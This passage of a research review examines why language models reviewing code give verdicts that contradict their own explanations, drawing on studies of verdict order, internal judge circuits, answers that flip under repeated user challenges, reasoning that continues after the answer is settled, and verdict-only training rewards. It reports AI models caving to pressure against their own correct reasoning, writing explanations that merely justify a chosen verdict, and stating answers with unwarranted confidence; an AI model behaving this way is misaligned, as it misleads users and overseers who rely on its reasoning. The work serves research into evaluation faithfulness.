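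Two coding agents without this training did better. Claude Code scored 78.5 and OpenAI's Codex 81.4 without the hint, though both could look up other parts of the project. The researchers treat that test as exploratory because an agent's score also depends on which files it reads.

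## Writing the verdict before or after the explanation

DAGVUL makes a model write its evidence before its conclusion, while the reviews that Jin and Chen counted put the verdict first. A contradiction between the evidence and the verdict means something different in each case, even if the two reviews contain the same sentences.

### Two contradictions that look alike

A verdict-first review of the faulty sum_squares might read, "Correct. int() turns 1.4 into 1 instead of 2." The model may have detected the fault only while describing what the code does, when it could no longer change the verdict.

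In a reasoning-first review, the same sentences appear in reverse order: "int() turns 1.4 into 1 instead of 2. Correct." The verdict comes after the description of the bug, as it did in chat-bison's review. Either the model gave its analysis too little weight, or something else in the prompt outweighed it.

The published examples include both kinds:

| Review | Written first | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
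| The contradictions counted by Jin and Chen | verdict | The explanation argued against the verdict, in either direction |
| GPT-3.5 on the cubeSum function, answering the leading question | verdict | It rejected correct code for cubing exactly the numbers it should cube |
| GPT-3.5's test report on cubeSum | working | It calculated the right result, 288, and then failed the code |
| GPT-3.5's test report on the calculator | test results | The results matched its expectations, but it failed the code |
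| Chat-bison on the semicolon filter | analysis | It described the security hole and then declared the code safe |

When a model gives its verdict first, it usually writes an explanation that fits, so contradictions are uncommon. Ullah and colleagues give an example. A C function replaces special characters in a user's text with longer codes. Its buffer allows four bytes for each character, but the code for an ampersand takes five. The function accepts up to 31 characters, so 31 ampersands need 155 bytes, and the buffer has 129.

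Given the same prompt about this function ten times, codechat-bison called the code vulnerable nine times and safe once. In one of the "vulnerable" answers, it wrongly said that the code doesn't check the length of the input. In the "safe" answer, it said that a variable keeps track of the position in the buffer, which is true but doesn't make the code safe, since nothing compares that position with the buffer's size. Neither explanation mentions the ampersand. Each supports its own verdict, so the reader sees no contradiction that would suggest something is wrong.

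Earlier text can influence scores in a similar way. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-4 rated summaries on four qualities in a single answer. Its later scores followed the earlier ones far more closely than they should have, and they agreed less with human experts' scores than the earlier ones did.

### Asking for an explanation changes the verdict

Jin and Chen's three prompts differ in what they request after the verdict: nothing, an explanation, or an explanation and a repair. These are the error rates for three of the five models:

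| Model | The prompt asks for | HumanEval: correct code rejected | HumanEval: buggy code accepted | MBPP: correct code rejected | MBPP: buggy code accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | verdict only | 26.2% | 2.4% | 35.9% | 3.7% |
| | verdict, explanation | 58.5% | 0% | 74.1% | 0% |
| | verdict, explanation, repair | 73.2% | 0% | 87.9% | near 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | verdict only | 25.6% | 8.5% | 34.7% | 10.3% |
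| | verdict, explanation | 23.2% | 7.3% | 35.1% | 11.1% |
| | verdict, explanation, repair | 34.1% | 5.5% | 39.6% | 7.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | verdict only | 35.9% | 6.7% | 60.9% | 5.3% |
| | verdict, explanation | 31.1% | 14.6% | 47.8% | 7.1% |
| | verdict, explanation, repair | 48.8% | 4.9% | 74.3% | 4.3% |

On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 43 of the 164 correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 120 when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a repair. With the longer prompt, it also caught the 4 buggy programs it had previously accepted, but its overall accuracy fell from 86% to 63%.

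GPT-4o gave these verdicts before writing any explanation. Only the prompt had changed, so the additional rejections can't come from anything the model worked out in writing. The request alone made it stricter, much as the leading question did to GPT-3.5.

Jin and Chen's more convincing explanation, which they give among their study's limitations, is that a longer prompt may signal different review criteria to the model. They also suggest that richer prompts can bring out "deeper auditing behavior", but a deeper audit should make a model better at telling correct programs from buggy ones, and GPT-4o got worse at it.

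The wording of the longest prompt may partly explain the increase in false rejections. Two of its three steps apply only to faulty code, which implies that there is a fault to find. But the middle prompt requires a reason for either verdict, and it had already raised GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval from 26.2% to 58.5%. The wording can therefore explain at most the further increase under the longest prompt.

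Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejection rate on HumanEval also rose, but much less than GPT-4o's, from 26.2% to 36.0%. Llama's rate rose from 57.3% to 86.6% with a request for an explanation, and adding a request for a repair made no further difference. The request for an explanation barely affected Gemini.

Mistral became more lenient with the middle prompt, accepting 8 more correct HumanEval programs but also 13 more buggy ones. Only the request for a repair made it stricter. Developers therefore can't assume that asking for reasons will make a model review code more carefully, or that it will affect every model the same way.

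### Where the figures disagree

Some of these shifts are less certain than the table suggests, because Jin and Chen's baseline rates for the longest prompt differ from their main results:

| Correct code rejected with the longest prompt | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, main results | 73.2% | 87.9% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o, baseline | 70.7% | 88.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemini, main results | 34.1% | 39.6% | 32.5% |
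| Gemini, baseline | 25.0% | 30.1% | 20.0% |

GPT-4o's figures are at most 2.5 points apart, far less than the effect of the prompt. Gemini's are 9 to 12.5 points apart. In the baseline, Gemini rejected correct code slightly less often than when it gave only a verdict (25.6%, 34.7% and 25.0%), so its apparent shift towards strictness may just be variation between runs. The baseline table also lists Mistral Small 3.2, although the text names version 3.1.

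The paper's text also has smaller mismatches with its table and printed prompt. The text gives Claude's false rejections on HumanEval as 36.0% for both longer prompts, but the table has 34.1% for the middle one. The text also says that the prompt design follows earlier methods and that the model explains any discrepancies first, but the printed prompt asks for YES or NO first. The order matters because the analysis could influence the verdict in those earlier methods.

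### Letting the model analyse the code first

GPT-3.5 missed an unchecked file opening when Ullah and colleagues asked about it directly, and found it when they had the model work in steps. The function's last lines are, in effect:

```c
FILE *fp = fopen(full_path, "r");
while (fgets(data, 256, fp) != NULL) {
    /* process the file */
}
```

If the file can't be opened, fopen returns NULL, a pointer to nothing, and fgets then tries to read through it. The program will usually crash.

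The step-by-step prompt told GPT-3.5 to act as a security expert and to summarise the code, list the parts that could cause the flaw, examine each one and then conclude. GPT-3.5 listed two calls that could return NULL and found that the code checks the result of the first, realpath, but not that of the second, fopen. The direct answer contained no text in which the model could have made this comparison.

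This prompt added an expert role as well as changing the order, but the role probably wasn't what helped. On the 48 hand-written samples, half of them patched, GPT-3.5 was right 26 times when asked directly, 28 times with only the expert role and 33 times with the procedure, where it left one sample unanswered. GPT-4 was right 27, 28 and 41 times under the same three conditions.

Writing an analysis first helps only if the model can produce a good one. Starting with "Let's think step by step" helped GPT-3.5, which was right 27 times, much less than it helped GPT-4, which was right 34 times. The procedure lowered CodeLlama 34B's correct answers from 29 to 20.

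Jin and Chen tried analysis-first prompts in their earlier study, which used only correct programs. One prompt told the model to list what the requirement demands, check the code against each item and then decide. The other told it to describe the required behaviour and the code's actual behaviour separately before comparing them. This is how often GPT-4o accepted the correct programs:

| Prompt | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
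|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 52.4% | 63.7% | 62.5% |
| Verdict, explanation, repair | 11.0% | 30.9% | 30.0% |
| List of demands, then verdict | 72.0% | 48.3% | 70.0% |
| Comparison of behaviours, then verdict | 85.4% | 68.9% | 90.0% |

The paper overstates the benefit. It describes the rise from 52.4% to 72.0% as 61 percentage points, but the rise is about 20. It also says both prompts did better across all models and collections, although the list of demands lowered GPT-4o's result on MBPP by 15 points.

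More seriously, the study included no buggy programs, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o judged better or just accepted more. The new prompts also dropped the request for a repair, so the order isn't the only change. Acceptance rates were also unstable between the two studies. With a verdict-only prompt, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct HumanEval programs in the first study and 73.8% in the second.

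### Experiments that swap only the order

Research on rating dialogues has tested the effect of order more cleanly. In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) had four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate 25 sets of dialogues with known problems, such as repetition or contradictions, on a scale from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). The prompts asked for JSON containing only a score, a score followed by reasons, or reasons followed by a score.

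The model gpt-4-0613 gave an average score of 3.13 without reasons, 3.26 with reasons after the score and 5.34 with reasons before it. Its average rose substantially only when the reasons came first. For gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, the average rose across the same three conditions, from 4.51 to 5.49 to 7.66. The order made little difference for the later gpt-4-1106, which averaged 7.69 with the score first and 7.54 with the reasons first.

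Chen and colleagues report that the reasons were similar in both orders, but gpt-4-0613 gave a milder score when the score came first. This resembles passing the code and then listing its faults. The differences shrank when the researchers removed some special rules from the prompt, including one about giving more weight to serious issues. They did not compare the scores with human ratings, so the harsher scores weren't necessarily more accurate.

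*Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) reports that writing the analysis before the rating worked better than the reverse order on 85% of the evaluation metrics. When the researchers examined the failures, they found that ratings written first did not always match the reasons that followed, while ratings written after the analysis consistently matched it. If this carried over to code review, putting the explanation first would remove most contradictions, though chat-bison's review of the semicolon filter shows that some would remain.

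### When the order on the page is misleading

A model can give its verdict first even when the prompt asks for reasoning first. *BoRP* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to formulate a rationale and then assign a score based on it, but restricts the answer to a single line that starts with the score. A model without hidden reasoning has nowhere to write the rationale before the score, so the required format overrides the order of the instructions. A JSON format that puts the verdict field before the explanation field can have the same effect.

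A reasoning model can reason at length before writing an answer that starts with the verdict. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) required a verdict on the first line and a short justification after it. When they limited GPT-5.2 to 1,024 tokens, 19.3% of its answers had no verdict line, compared with 0.6% at 4,096 tokens. A first-line verdict needs only a few tokens, so the model had most likely used up its tokens on reasoning before it began the answer.

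Contradictions were rare under this protocol. Three judge models read the answers of 68 models, and for a typical model they agreed with the verdict line on 96.8% to 99.9% of answers. One exception was a version of gpt-oss-20b altered to remove its tendency to refuse requests. It wrote "vulnerable" for both the vulnerable and the patched function in 99% of pairs, and the judges agreed with its verdict line on only 63% to 66% of answers.

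The judge gpt-oss-120b disagreed with the verdict line more often than the other two judges did, nearly always because it classified an answer as describing vulnerable code when the verdict line was "not vulnerable". It did this 728 times for Qwen3.6-27B, but 450 of these answers were about patched functions, so at most 278 could be confirmed cases. Many of the 278 may be the judge's mistakes, since the other two judges found far fewer disagreements.

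The order also affects which verdict a program extracts from a contradictory answer. The extraction program in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judge models, first searches for a marked verdict, such as one in a box or in bold. If it finds none, it checks whether the answer begins with "correct" or "incorrect", and if not, it takes whichever of the two words appears last. It would record "correct" for the answer "Correct. But int() drops the fraction, so the result is incorrect". If the answer began with "Looks correct" instead, the program would probably record "incorrect".

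Models that answer briefly can also be overconfident. In *RTLReviewBench*, the models that answered in under 100 tokens gave their verdicts with almost full confidence but were wrong between a sixth and a third of the time. Gemma 4 reported full confidence on 224 of 228 modules. The confidence of models that reasoned at length was much closer to their accuracy. The length of the reasoning may not be the cause, since these are different models, but a confidence score beside a short verdict is a poor reason to ignore the explanation.

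### Separate parts for judging and answering

Timing can't explain why a model contradicts an analysis it has already written. One possible reason is that the model judges the code in one part of its network and turns that judgement into an answer in another. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence of such a division in five open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The tasks included judging grammar, comparing sentences and rating reviews, but none involved code.

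The researchers began with pairs of prompts that should get opposite ratings from 1 to 5. For each prompt, they calculated the expected rating

EV = Σ r × P(r)

where P(r) is the probability that the model gives the rating r. They then estimated how much each connection inside the network contributed to the difference between the two expected ratings. To check the estimates, they ran the model on the second prompt while restoring the most important connections to the values they had on the first. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, 200 connections or fewer were enough to recover nearly all of the difference.

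They repeated the procedure with the same material but asked for a category, such as yes or no, instead of a rating. They call the connections that mattered for both formats the Latent Evaluator, which lies in the middle and later layers. The connections that mattered for only one format are the Task Formatters, mostly near the end of the network. In Gemma-3-12B, they analysed 17 attention heads, which move information between tokens, on the grammar task. Three mattered for both formats, nine only for ratings and five only for categories.

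Disabling the shared part destroyed the models' ability to rate. In four of the five models, it usually did less damage to factual knowledge than disabling an equal number of random components. Qwen2.5-7B's score on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48%, while random removal lowered it to about 20%. Gemma-3-12B was the exception. Its score fell from 79% to 18%, while random removal lowered it only to 56%.

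In the most direct test, the researchers recorded the activity of the shared part while a model processed a prompt that deserved five stars, then inserted it while the same model answered a yes-or-no question whose natural answer was "No". If the shared part carries the judgement, the answer should change to "Yes". In Qwen2.5-7B, it changed in at least 99% of cases on three of the five tasks and on all of the few usable pairs in a fourth. But in 16 of the 24 combinations reported, it changed less than half of the time, and in Llama the rate never exceeded a quarter.

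Feldhus and colleagues think the failures happen because the last stage doesn't always pass on the judgement it receives. They concede that the shared activity in those models could also be specific to one format, which would make the division less clean than they propose. In other experiments, they changed the ratings by shifting the activity along a single direction, which supports their reading.

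In code review, this would mean that a model could detect a bug, describe it in the explanation and still write "correct" because the last stage failed to turn the judgement into the right word. That could happen whether the verdict came before or after the explanation. But the study compared ratings with categories, not the two orders, so it supports this account of contradictory acceptance only by analogy.

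The closest evidence from code comes from Cichoń and Dmitruk, who trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six open models as the models processed vulnerable functions and their patched versions. On pairs of equal length, the classifier ranked the vulnerable version as more suspicious 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' written verdicts were near chance for three models and reached only 55% to 57% for the other three.

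The models therefore contained information that they didn't use in their verdicts, though it wasn't necessarily knowledge of the vulnerability. A classifier that only counted words in the code reached 64%, and the researchers found that the signal tracks code that a patch adds, so the classifier may have learned what a patch looks like.

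## Whether the verdict follows from the reasoning

In a contradictory acceptance, the information that the verdict leaves unused is in plain sight, because the review itself describes the fault. This suggests an argument about how the model reached its verdict:

1. The explanation describes the code as faulty.
2. A verdict derived from that explanation would be "faulty".
3. The verdict is "correct".
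4. So the model did not derive this verdict from this explanation.

The conclusion holds for every review that gives its verdict first, whether or not the review contradicts itself. The argument is therefore informative only about reviews that give their reasoning first, such as chat-bison's review of the semicolon filter.

The third premise is the easiest to check, although an extraction program can record the wrong word. The first fails when the explanation mentions a weakness but concludes that the requirement permits it, though such a review does not contradict itself. The second premise is weaker than it looks, and the conclusion is easy to overinterpret.

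The most direct experiments on these points use maths problems and general-knowledge questions, so applying their results to code review is an inference. A reviewer chooses between two verdicts with the whole program in view, while a maths problem can have any number as its answer.

### Passing the code by a more lenient rule

The second premise assumes that a reviewer who finds a fault must judge the code incorrect. A model may instead judge code incorrect only when the fault seems serious. Its verdict of "correct" would then follow from its explanation, though by a rule that nobody asked it to apply.

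Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, found something similar when language models marked maths exams. They collected 224 answers by high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems, and had experts score them against a step-by-step marking scheme. Four models then received the problem, the reference solution with its scheme and the student's answer, and had to analyse the steps before giving a score. Gemini 3 Pro gave the same score as the experts 37.7% of the time and was at least two points off 28.7% of the time. Human markers applied the scheme more consistently. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, the two human scores matched in 82% of cases and never differed by two points or more.

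In one case, a student simplifying a trigonometric function wrote 2 sin 2x where the correct term was sin 2x. The expert gave 2 points out of 14, because the rest of the answer analysed the wrong function. Gemini labelled the mistake a "Major Error" but gave 11 points. Its stated reason was that the later steps earned credit as "Error Carried Forward", the practice of rewarding sound work that starts from an earlier wrong result.

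In another example, a student checked only the first three terms of a sequence before declaring it geometric, and later left the first term out of a sum. For n = 2, the student's formula gives 3, but the terms add up to 8. Gemini identified both mistakes and deducted 4 points, for a score of 10 out of 14. The expert's score was 5.

Mao and colleagues conclude that Gemini's problem in these two cases was less in detecting the error than in deciding how many points to deduct for it. They sorted the 64 answers on which Gemini was at least two points off. In 26, the disagreement was about how severely to penalise a mistake, and in 20, Gemini was too lenient about gaps in the logic. We can't tell from these totals how often Gemini had named the mistake it under-penalised, so the two cases show that the behaviour occurs but not how often.

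The first case isn't really a contradiction, since Gemini stated its rule and the score follows from it. A reviewer of sum_squares could apply a rule like that less visibly. The faulty function is right for whole numbers and negative fractions, so a lenient model might consider it mostly right. A score out of 14 would show that leniency, but a reviewer with only two verdicts has to call the function either correct or incorrect.

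If leniency explains many of the cases where a model describes a bug and still accepts the code, those cases should mostly involve bugs that affect few inputs, and rarely programs that always fail. Jin and Chen label each bug's type and symptom but not how many inputs it affects, which could be measured by running the buggy and fixed versions on the same inputs. Another test would be to state in the prompt that code is correct only if it meets the requirement for every permitted input. Any contradictions that persisted would need a different explanation.

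### Slips and overrides

A verdict can also contradict an explanation that strongly influenced it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model shown sum_squares would write "correct" with a probability of 0.9 if it had to answer at once, but only 0.03 after writing that int() turns 1.4 into 1. About three reviews in a hundred would then contradict themselves by chance, even though the analysis had lowered the probability of "correct" by 87 percentage points. The conclusion in step 4 would be true of those three verdicts, but they would not show that the model ignores its analysis.

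A researcher could test whether the contradiction is random or systematic by keeping the analysis fixed and sampling the verdict a hundred times. If only three of the verdicts were "correct", the contradiction was due to chance, but if ninety were, something else in the prompt outweighed the analysis. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so a contradiction there is very unlikely to come from random sampling.

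In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) studied contradictions that don't look like simple slips. They asked reasoning models a question, then challenged the answer eight times without offering new evidence. The challenges ranged from "Are you sure?" to appeals to experts and suggestions of a specific wrong answer. For every reply, they recorded whether the final answer was right and whether the chain of thought had reached the right answer. To assess the chain of thought, they used a judge model, Qwen3-32B, which read it alone, without seeing the question or the correct answer.

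One question was about where tonsillar tissue is commonly found, and the right option was C. After "Are you sure?", Qwen3-32B reasoned its way back to C and ended its chain of thought with "The answer is C", but then answered D.

The main measurement concerns questions that a model first answered correctly and later got wrong. At the first wrong answer, Li, Krishnan and Padman checked whether the chain of thought still reached the right one. Qwen3-32B can run with its thinking mode on or off, which allowed them to compare the same model on the same questions. The counts in the fourth column come from their percentages:

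| Questions | Thinking mode | First wrong answers | Reasoning still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, four options | on | 67 | 34 (50.7%) |
| | off | 179 | 23 (12.8%) |
| MMLU-Pro, up to ten options | on | 40 | 20 (50.0%) |
| | off | 82 | 12 (14.6%) |

Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that the separate reasoning creates the gap between reasoning and answer, but the counts support a weaker claim. With thinking on, wrong answers that contradicted correct reasoning rose by 11 on the first set of questions and by 8 on the second, while wrong answers that followed from wrong reasoning fell from 156 to 33 and from 70 to 20. The share of wrong answers that contradicted the reasoning therefore rose from about 13% to 50% mostly because thinking prevented ordinary mistakes.

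The results for two other models are similar but much less certain. GPT-OSS-20B, which also reasons in a separate channel, had the right reasoning in 9 of its 17 first wrong answers on MMLU-Pro. Gemma-4-31B, which had its thinking mode switched off and reasoned within its answer, had the right reasoning in 2 of 9. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, Qwen3-32B had the right reasoning in 8 of 25. Li, Krishnan and Padman suggest that arithmetic leaves less room for a gap between reasoning and answer because the answer is the last step of the calculation. A verdict on code seems closer to the multiple-choice case, since it is a separate judgement that follows the analysis.

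Li, Krishnan and Padman measured the probability of each option after the reasoning ended and before the model answered. In 84% of the cases where the reasoning was right and the answer wrong, the right letter was the most probable, with an average probability of 0.82. Most of these answers would have been right if the model had always written the most probable letter. That leaves either chance in sampling or an influence that the measurement doesn't reproduce. Li, Krishnan and Padman favour the second explanation because the errors were concentrated among the challenges that named a specific wrong option.

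The findings depend on the judge reading the reasoning correctly. When GPT-4o read 100 of the contradictory cases, it extracted the same answer as the judge from the reasoning in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and extracted a different answer in one. Those 13 cases matter for the first premise because reasoning without a clear conclusion can't contradict the final answer.

Li, Krishnan and Padman tried to fix disagreements between a model's reasoning and its answer by having the model rewrite the answer to match the reasoning. On the general-knowledge questions, the rewrite hurt in 56% of such cases and helped in 13%, and final accuracy fell by 2.6 points. They attribute this to the reasoning, which by then contained both the right option and the one the user had pushed. Some of the disagreements may also have been right answers that followed wrong reasoning, and the rewrite would make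 those wrong. The same fix would be risky for Llama's code reviews, since some of the code it accepted while describing a fault was correct.

A code review seldom goes through eight rounds of objections, but it may go through one, for example when a developer replies that the reported behaviour is intended. It is an open question whether a model reviewing code would then change its verdict before it changes its reasoning. The prompt alone can also put pressure on a model, as the leading question did with GPT-3.5.

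### What agreement can and cannot show

Even the models that contradicted themselves most in Jin and Chen's tests did so in only about 5% of reviews. In the rest, the explanation agreed with the verdict, but the verdict can't have followed from the explanation because it came first. The model may have written the explanation to suit the verdict, as codechat-bison seems to have done when it justified both "vulnerable" and "safe" for the same function.

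One early judgement could also produce both parts. Suppose that a model forms an impression of the code as it reads it. The explanation matches this impression except with probability a, the verdict matches it except with probability b, and the two errors are independent. With two possible verdicts, the explanation and the verdict disagree with probability

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

With a = b = 0.02, this comes to 0.039, so the verdict contradicts the explanation in about 4% of the reviews even though the model never uses the explanation to reach the verdict. A model that derives every verdict from its explanation but miswrites 4% of the verdicts would produce the same rate.

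A low contradiction rate shows that explanations and verdicts are related, but it can't show whether the explanation produces the verdict. If the two were unrelated and each were favorable for half of the programs, half of the reviews would contradict themselves.

Reasoning and answers also rarely disagree outside code. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) had six models reason through general-knowledge questions in six languages before answering. They removed the final answer from each chain of thought and had a judge model, Llama 4 Scout, decide which option the reasoning supported. The reasoning failed to support the model's answer in 0.9% to 3.1% of cases in English and 8.5% to 13.3% in Korean.

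In English, the rates of contradiction between the reasoning and the final answer rose to between 3.4% and 12.9% when that answer was wrong. A model that describes a real bug and still accepts the code has always given a wrong verdict, so a rate calculated over all code reviews understates how common these contradictions are among wrong verdicts. In at least 87% of the English errors, the reasoning supported the wrong answer. If models behave similarly when reviewing code, most false acceptances come with an explanation that defends the code.

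In English, Qwen3-32B's rate of mismatches between its reasoning and its answer fell from 2.2% to 0.9% when it used its thinking mode. This is compatible with the results on challenged answers because nobody disputed the model's answers here. Separate reasoning may be more consistent with the answer until someone pushes back.

The judge is a weak point in this study. It was checked against human annotators on only 24 comparisons and chose the same answer in 15 of them (62.5%). The rate was also meant to include reasoning too inconclusive to support any option, but the automated run kept only cases where the judge picked a letter. The comparisons between right and wrong answers are probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

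### When the last line decides

To test whether the reasoning affects the verdict, a researcher has to change the reasoning. A reasoning-first model draws its verdict from p(v | x, e), so the researcher can edit the explanation e and see whether the verdict changes.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, took worked solutions to GSM8K problems, each ending in a line such as "The answer is 24", and changed only the number in that line. Garcia then gave a model the question and the altered solution. A model that relied on the working would still give the right answer.

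| Model | Gave the wrong answer from the last line | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 73% | 27% |
| Qwen3 14B | 48% | 52% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 30% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1% | 94% |

The small models could rarely solve the problems without the working. Qwen 2.5 3B was right 6% of the time when given only the question and 97% of the time when given the unaltered solution. In a separate test with the answer line removed, it was right 58% of the time, so it could often get the answer from the working when none was stated.

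The table makes the effect of size look somewhat clearer than it is. Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral were tested on a version with a more strongly worded wrong ending, while Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 32B were tested on a plainer one. With the plainer version, Qwen 2.5 7B followed the wrong line 59% of the time, the 14B model 6% and the 32B model 1%. The 100% for the 7B model also counts answers with the wrong sign. A strict count gives 30%, though the model gave no right answers by either count. The rate still declines with size, but Garcia tested no model larger than 32B, which leaves out the large commercial models that many people use to review code.

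The position of the wrong answer mattered. When Garcia moved it to a header above the question, Qwen 2.5 7B followed it only 2% of the time. When the working contained errors but the last line gave the right answer, Qwen 2.5 3B was right 95% of the time and Qwen3 8B 98.7%. Qwen 2.5 3B also followed a wrong last line 69% of the time when it had written the working itself.

A model that reasons before giving its verdict can also describe a bug and still declare the code correct. It might write that int() turns 1.4 into 1, add that "overall, the function does what the task asks", and then give the verdict "correct". If the verdict repeats the summary sentence, the model did derive its verdict from its explanation, but from the one sentence that was wrong. Step 4 of the argument would then be false, though the contradiction hides this, and we would need to explain why the model ignored the bug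 when it wrote the summary. Small models like Llama 3.1 8B seem most likely to copy the summary this way, if the results for arithmetic carry over.

### A warning about earlier experiments

Garcia also used these results to question how other researchers have tested whether reasoning matters. In a corruption study, researchers add errors to part of a chain of thought and measure how much the model's accuracy falls. If accuracy falls most when the errors are in the last third, they conclude that the last steps contribute most to the answer.

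Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on GSM8K solutions in their usual form fell from 97% to 21% when Garcia corrupted the last third, but hardly changed when the errors were in the first or middle third. After Garcia removed just the sentence that states the answer, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%, so the original test had mostly measured where the answer was written. Errors in the middle third then did the most damage, lowering accuracy by about 6 points.

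Garcia recommends three checks for such studies: measuring how well the model does from the question alone, reporting where the chain of thought states its answer, and corrupting each part of the chain separately. A corruption study of code reviews would need the same checks. If the analysis contains a sentence like "so the code is vulnerable", editing that sentence would show that the model uses its own summary, but it would be little evidence of whether the description of the bug had any effect.

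### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

A model can write its reasoning first and still settle on an answer before the reasoning reaches it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested for this in nine open models on seven sets of problems in maths, logic, planning and science. They divided each chain of thought into steps and, after each step, converted the network's internal activity into probabilities for the next word. They counted the model as committed when the probability of the correct answer passed 0.3, and compared that point with when the correct answer first appeared in the text.

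The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, and agreement varied more between problems than between models. On ProsQA planning puzzles, agreement for Qwen2.5-32B was only 4.4%. Across all models, detectors flagged 168,302 mismatches, with some steps counted more than once. In 58.0% of these, the internal answer had already stabilised while the model kept writing what looked like deliberation.

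Two checks suggest that much of this later text did not contribute to the final answer. Replacing steps of this kind with text from elsewhere changed final accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps reduced accuracy more. Cutting the reasoning off at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step.

If a reviewer has settled on "correct" before it starts its analysis, the analysis might describe a real bug without changing the verdict. A reasoning-first review would then behave like a verdict-first one. Li, Yang and colleagues provide evidence that models settle early on right answers, but their method tracks only the probability of the right answer. It would not count a model as committed if the model settled early on "correct" for buggy code. Every confirmed case involves a wrong verdict, so applying their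 finding here requires assuming that models also settle early on wrong answers.

Garcia's results seem to point the other way. When Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5 3B after the first step of its reasoning and asked for the answer, it was right 2% of the time, compared with 56% after the complete reasoning. Of the questions it eventually got right, it answered fewer than 5% correctly after the first step, and the same was true of the 7B model.

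The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. A model that calculates for six steps, reaches its answer and then writes four more steps would pass Garcia's test for genuine calculation, yet those last four steps are the kind that Li, Yang and colleagues count. The studies also use different tasks. A small model can't guess the answer to a word problem, but it may have a good idea of a multiple-choice answer as soon as it has read the question.

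When reviewing code, a model probably needs to reason through some bugs but not others. It may recognise a familiar bug immediately, but it may have to work through arithmetic to tell whether a buffer overflows. GPT-4 did better on the hand-written security samples when it analysed the code first, which suggests that at least some of its verdicts depended on the analysis, though its prompt had also changed.

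### Running the test on code

The same intervention would work on buggy/fixed pairs. Take a reasoning-first review of the faulty sum_squares and remove any sentence that states an overall conclusion. Then ask the model for a verdict many times under different conditions:

| Text placed before the verdict | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How often the model passes the code without any analysis |
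| The original analysis, naming the rounding bug | Whether a true description of the bug makes "faulty" more likely |
| The analysis with the rounding bug edited out | Whether the model relied on that description or on the rest of the text |
| An analysis of the repaired version | Whether a false claim that the function rounds up makes "correct" more likely |

The last condition is harder to interpret because a model that still answers "faulty" might be ignoring the analysis, or it might have checked the analysis against the code and rejected it as false, as a good reviewer should. Garcia's 32B model did the latter when it gave the right answer despite the wrong last line, and it would be odd to count that against it. The second and third conditions are easier to interpret because every statement in them can be true of the code. If the verdict stayed the same whether or not the analysis named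 the bug, that would support the claim that the verdict doesn't follow from the explanation much better than a contradiction alone can.

Testing the same programs with a stricter or looser definition of "correct" in the prompt would also show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from leniency.

### Training that rewards only the verdict

Reinforcement learning might loosen the connection between explanation and verdict. For code review, the simplest reward is

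R = 1 if v matches the label, and 0 otherwise

where v is the verdict. The explanation doesn't appear in the formula, so a review can earn the full reward whatever its explanation says.

This explains right verdicts with wrong reasons better than it explains confirmed cases. A review that rejects the faulty sum_squares because it "crashes on an empty list" gets a reward of 1, so training reinforces it. A review that describes the rounding bug and then passes the code gets 0, so the reward discourages confirmed cases whenever they occur in training.

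Label-only reward could still contribute indirectly. If a model can get the verdict right from surface features of the code, the reward doesn't require it to base the verdict on its explanation. The explanation might then name a bug that those features don't reveal, and the model would have had little training in changing its verdict to match.

Wrong labels would have a more direct effect. If the tests behind a training set used only whole numbers, the faulty sum_squares would pass and be labeled correct. The review "int() turns 1.4 into 1 instead of 2. Correct." would then earn the full reward, and a consistent review that rejected the code would earn nothing. Sun and colleagues found doubtful labels in their data on equivalent programs, which suggests that any large collection is likely to contain some errors of this kind. It is unknown whether there are enough of them to teach a model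 to describe a bug and still declare the code correct.

Rewarding a model when its reasoning agrees with its verdict could teach it to write reasoning that fits a verdict it has already chosen. Developers also have a reason not to train on the chain of thought, since it may be more revealing if training has not shaped it, although training then hasn't directly rewarded it for matching the answer. Anthropic (2025) reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a document describing the model's tests and known problems, that it has continued not to train on the model's chain of thought. The explanation printed in a review is separate text, so a developer could train on it without training on the chain of thought.

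System cards also describe a related problem called "answer thrashing", which has its own section in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Answer Thrashing*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model sometimes set out during training to write one word and produced another. It noticed the mistake and repeatedly failed to correct it, though it usually recovered. This is some evidence that a model's output can differ from the answer its own text is leading to, although this model, unlike chat-bison, recognised the discrepancy. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports a different problem, "a surprising number of cases" in which Anthropic found the model confidently stating an answer it was unsure of. The equivalent in code review would be a firm "correct" after a hesitant analysis, which would be a contradiction only if the analysis described a fault.

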